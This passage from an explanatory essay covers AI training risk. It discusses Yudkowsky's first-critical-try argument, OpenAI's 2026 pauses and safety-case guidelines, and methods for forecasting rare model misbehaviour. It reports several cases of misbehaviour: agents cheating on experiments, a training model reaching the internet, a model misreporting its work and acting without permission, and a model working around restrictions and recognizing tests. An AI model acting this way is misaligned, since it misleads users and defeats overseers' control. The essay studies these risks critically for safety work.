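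The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none of these attempts became a reported result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when no objective test can settle whether research is right, training pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Even correct findings could then add up to an overconfident safety assessment. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that has no objective test.

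A developer that considers only its own money has little reason to look for a fault before a $500 million run if repairing it afterwards costs a few thousand dollars, or even a few million. Cheap repairs also make iterative deployment more attractive.

### Failures that leave no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers must correctly align a system capable of killing everyone before they first run it, because a failure could leave nobody to fix it. He calls that first run the first critical try. He accepts that people usually solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again. But practice on weaker systems may not be enough, because a method can work on a system that can't overpower its makers and fail on one that can.

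People who favor iterative deployment can answer that ability grows in steps, and that a model one step short of catastrophe would probably misbehave in ways that people could survive and learn from. This has some support from 2026, when OpenAI stopped work several times after failures far short of catastrophe. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one failure to come without warning. The disagreement is largely about whether the last survivable failure would resemble the first unsurvivable one closely enough for the same fix to work on both.

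The price of a training run has almost no bearing on this dispute because it doesn't change how worried a developer is about extinction. A developer who agrees with Yudkowsky would want the analysis even if training were free.

Other critics want developers to justify their systems with a safety case before going ahead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both the development and the deployment of AI, so a developer might have to make its case before the model is finished.

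A developer using ordinary testing goes ahead unless a test finds a problem, while one using a safety case waits until it has an argument that others accept. A safety case can in principle catch dangers that no one has written a test for, because a gap in the argument is a reason to wait. But the argument still needs evidence about how the model will behave, which is hard to get before training.

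### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to a security incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that capability progress had sped up and that the company had promised to step in if it outpaced safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

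OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, to gather more evidence that the model would behave well. A developer worried only about wasting money might have done the same, since faults cost less to find in a small run. But it would have had no reason to stop the other runs, or to accept what OpenAI called "significant costs and delays" to its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20 percent to the computation used by the work it covered.

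The second pause followed another containment failure in September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the pause idled 100,000 chips at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, the prices Infobae assumed for Astra, it cost between $66 million and $92 million. The true figure could be lower if OpenAI used some of the chips for other work, or higher if it lost customers because of the delay.

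Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

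This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a finished model because of how it behaved, but both faults would also have annoyed paying customers. Altman said the model would not have been good for users and called the decision part of the normal course of business. As with missiles, the developer's own losses partly overlapped with losses to outsiders. A model that did what its customers wanted but harmed other people would have been a harder test of the company's rules.

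OpenAI also expected to lose much less than the cost of a full training run. It hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and to build later versions of GPT-6 from it. By mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, Epoch AI had tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether that model was built from the same base. If it was, the company lost some months of post-training and one release. A developer can more easily withhold a bad model when it can save most of its investment, so the decision is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the fault were in the base model.

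Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

Public pressure is harder to rule out as a motive. By early September, former researchers' warnings had spread widely, employees had resigned, and Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that OpenAI was so short of computing that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Chips that aren't training a model can serve customers, so a pause may have cost less that month than it appeared to. OpenAI didn't give the shortage as a reason, and the August pause came before the shortage was reported.

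OpenAI's own explanations mention money only as a cost of stopping. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that at the end of November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common standards, so that careful developers wouldn't fall behind. OpenAI had just paused without such standards, so Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* overstates the case when it concludes that no AI company would put safety first without shared rules. But by describing caution as a competitive disadvantage, OpenAI implies that caution is against its financial interest.

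### Safety cases for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the same day that news of the cancellation appeared. The paper proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

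The guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures:

- Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and track how often the model recognizes that it is being tested.
- They should use checkpoints from the run to attack their own containment, and repair any gaps they find.
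- They should keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.

Most of this is testing and control. The prior analysis is the developer's argument connecting them, which has to explain why these measures are enough for this particular run.

OpenAI would have several senior managers review each case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that safety would count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for training. The company may still gain from releasing a dangerous model, but the manager who approved the run would risk a worse review. The vetoes resemble the separate reporting channels of the missile programs' quality inspectors. However, the managers with a veto still work for the company, and the guidelines don't cover deployment.

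By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow OpenAI's releases. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on their alignment to prevent harm. Like putting a missile on a remote test stand, this limits the damage from unforeseen faults more than it helps find their causes.

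OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of ability. It suggests measuring ability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss. In the earlier invented example, the large run's loss of 2.03 equals a perplexity of about 7.6, and the larger proxy run's loss of 2.34 equals about 10.4.

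A developer could therefore use scaling laws to predict roughly when a model would reach the threshold. At the first threshold, the developer has to show whether it can still monitor the model reliably, and no scaling law for loss predicts that. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

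### Forecasting rare misbehaviour

A safety case needs evidence about failures that may be too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Testing a finished model is cheap compared with testing a missile. By the formula used earlier for test flights, a developer must run about 3 million queries without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model misbehaves less than once in a million queries. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, this would cost $30,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion would cost $30 million. Leading models answer billions of queries a day, so even that rate could mean several failures daily.

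Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare misbehaviour from far fewer queries than it would take to observe it. For each query, they measured how likely the model was to misbehave, even if it had never done so. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance of answering it. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows.

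The arithmetic is similar to OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, but it extrapolates to more queries instead of more computation. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01 percent chance of causing misbehaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, a drop in magnitude of a quarter. If the magnitude falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, the developer can estimate the probability for the worst query in 10,000, in 100,000 and so on.

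| Number of queries | Chance of misbehaviour on the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Calculated |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Calculated |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Calculated |

The real method fits a line to the ten highest results instead of two. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method guessed too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

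They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. In the cases that matter most, where the model hadn't yet preferred the bad option under any instructions tried, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently when doing real work.

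The method assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' prompts marked as toxic to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One cause of such errors is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to turn up in use. The ordinary prompts may contain no information about how the model will respond to it, in which case no way of drawing the line will correct the forecast.

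Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its behaviour on a small set of prompts better predicts its worst behaviour on a large set. In two artificial settings, a game with a secret password and a simple maze with traps, this training cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. It makes the model easier to analyze but may also change it in other ways.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by using an altered copy that gives them more often. The researchers collect the copy's harmful answers and calculate how likely the original model is to give the same ones. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is 1 in 100,000. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing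 many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more direct approach, in which the company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before release. Across all the versions, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by roughly ten times more.

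This method also reduces the risk that a model will recognize a test and behave better because of it, a problem missile engineers never had. GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests 5.4 percent of the time and identified simulated ones as tests 5.1 percent of the time, but it recognized some traditional tests almost every time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) found that outsiders can get useful estimates from public conversations, without a company's private data.

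OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would appear about 5,000 times daily. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises the method for losing precision where failures are rare and most severe. Users may also give a more capable model kinds of work that no past conversation contains.

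### What smaller models don't reveal

All of these forecasts start with a trained model. A developer can use them to avoid releasing a dangerous model, but only after paying for the training run. To find the danger before the run, the developer would have to predict it from smaller or earlier models, as developers do with loss.

The model OpenAI built for long tasks shows why this is difficult. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around. This persistence made it both useful and dangerous. In tests of the earlier models, the restrictions would have seemed to work, because those models gave up before finding the weakness.

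Behaviour also doesn't reliably improve from one version to the next. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it checked in simulated coding work, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra.

Some changes may also happen within a single increase in scale. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older forum post, cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, and infers that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase. This is only indirect evidence, because learning from examples is an ability and not a dangerous tendency, but a developer that tested at a tenth of the final scale could have missed the change.

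Small models are still useful for developing repairs. The repairs Chen and colleagues developed on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those small models already had the faults, which a developer can't count on. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for them, and could become dangerous in stronger ones.
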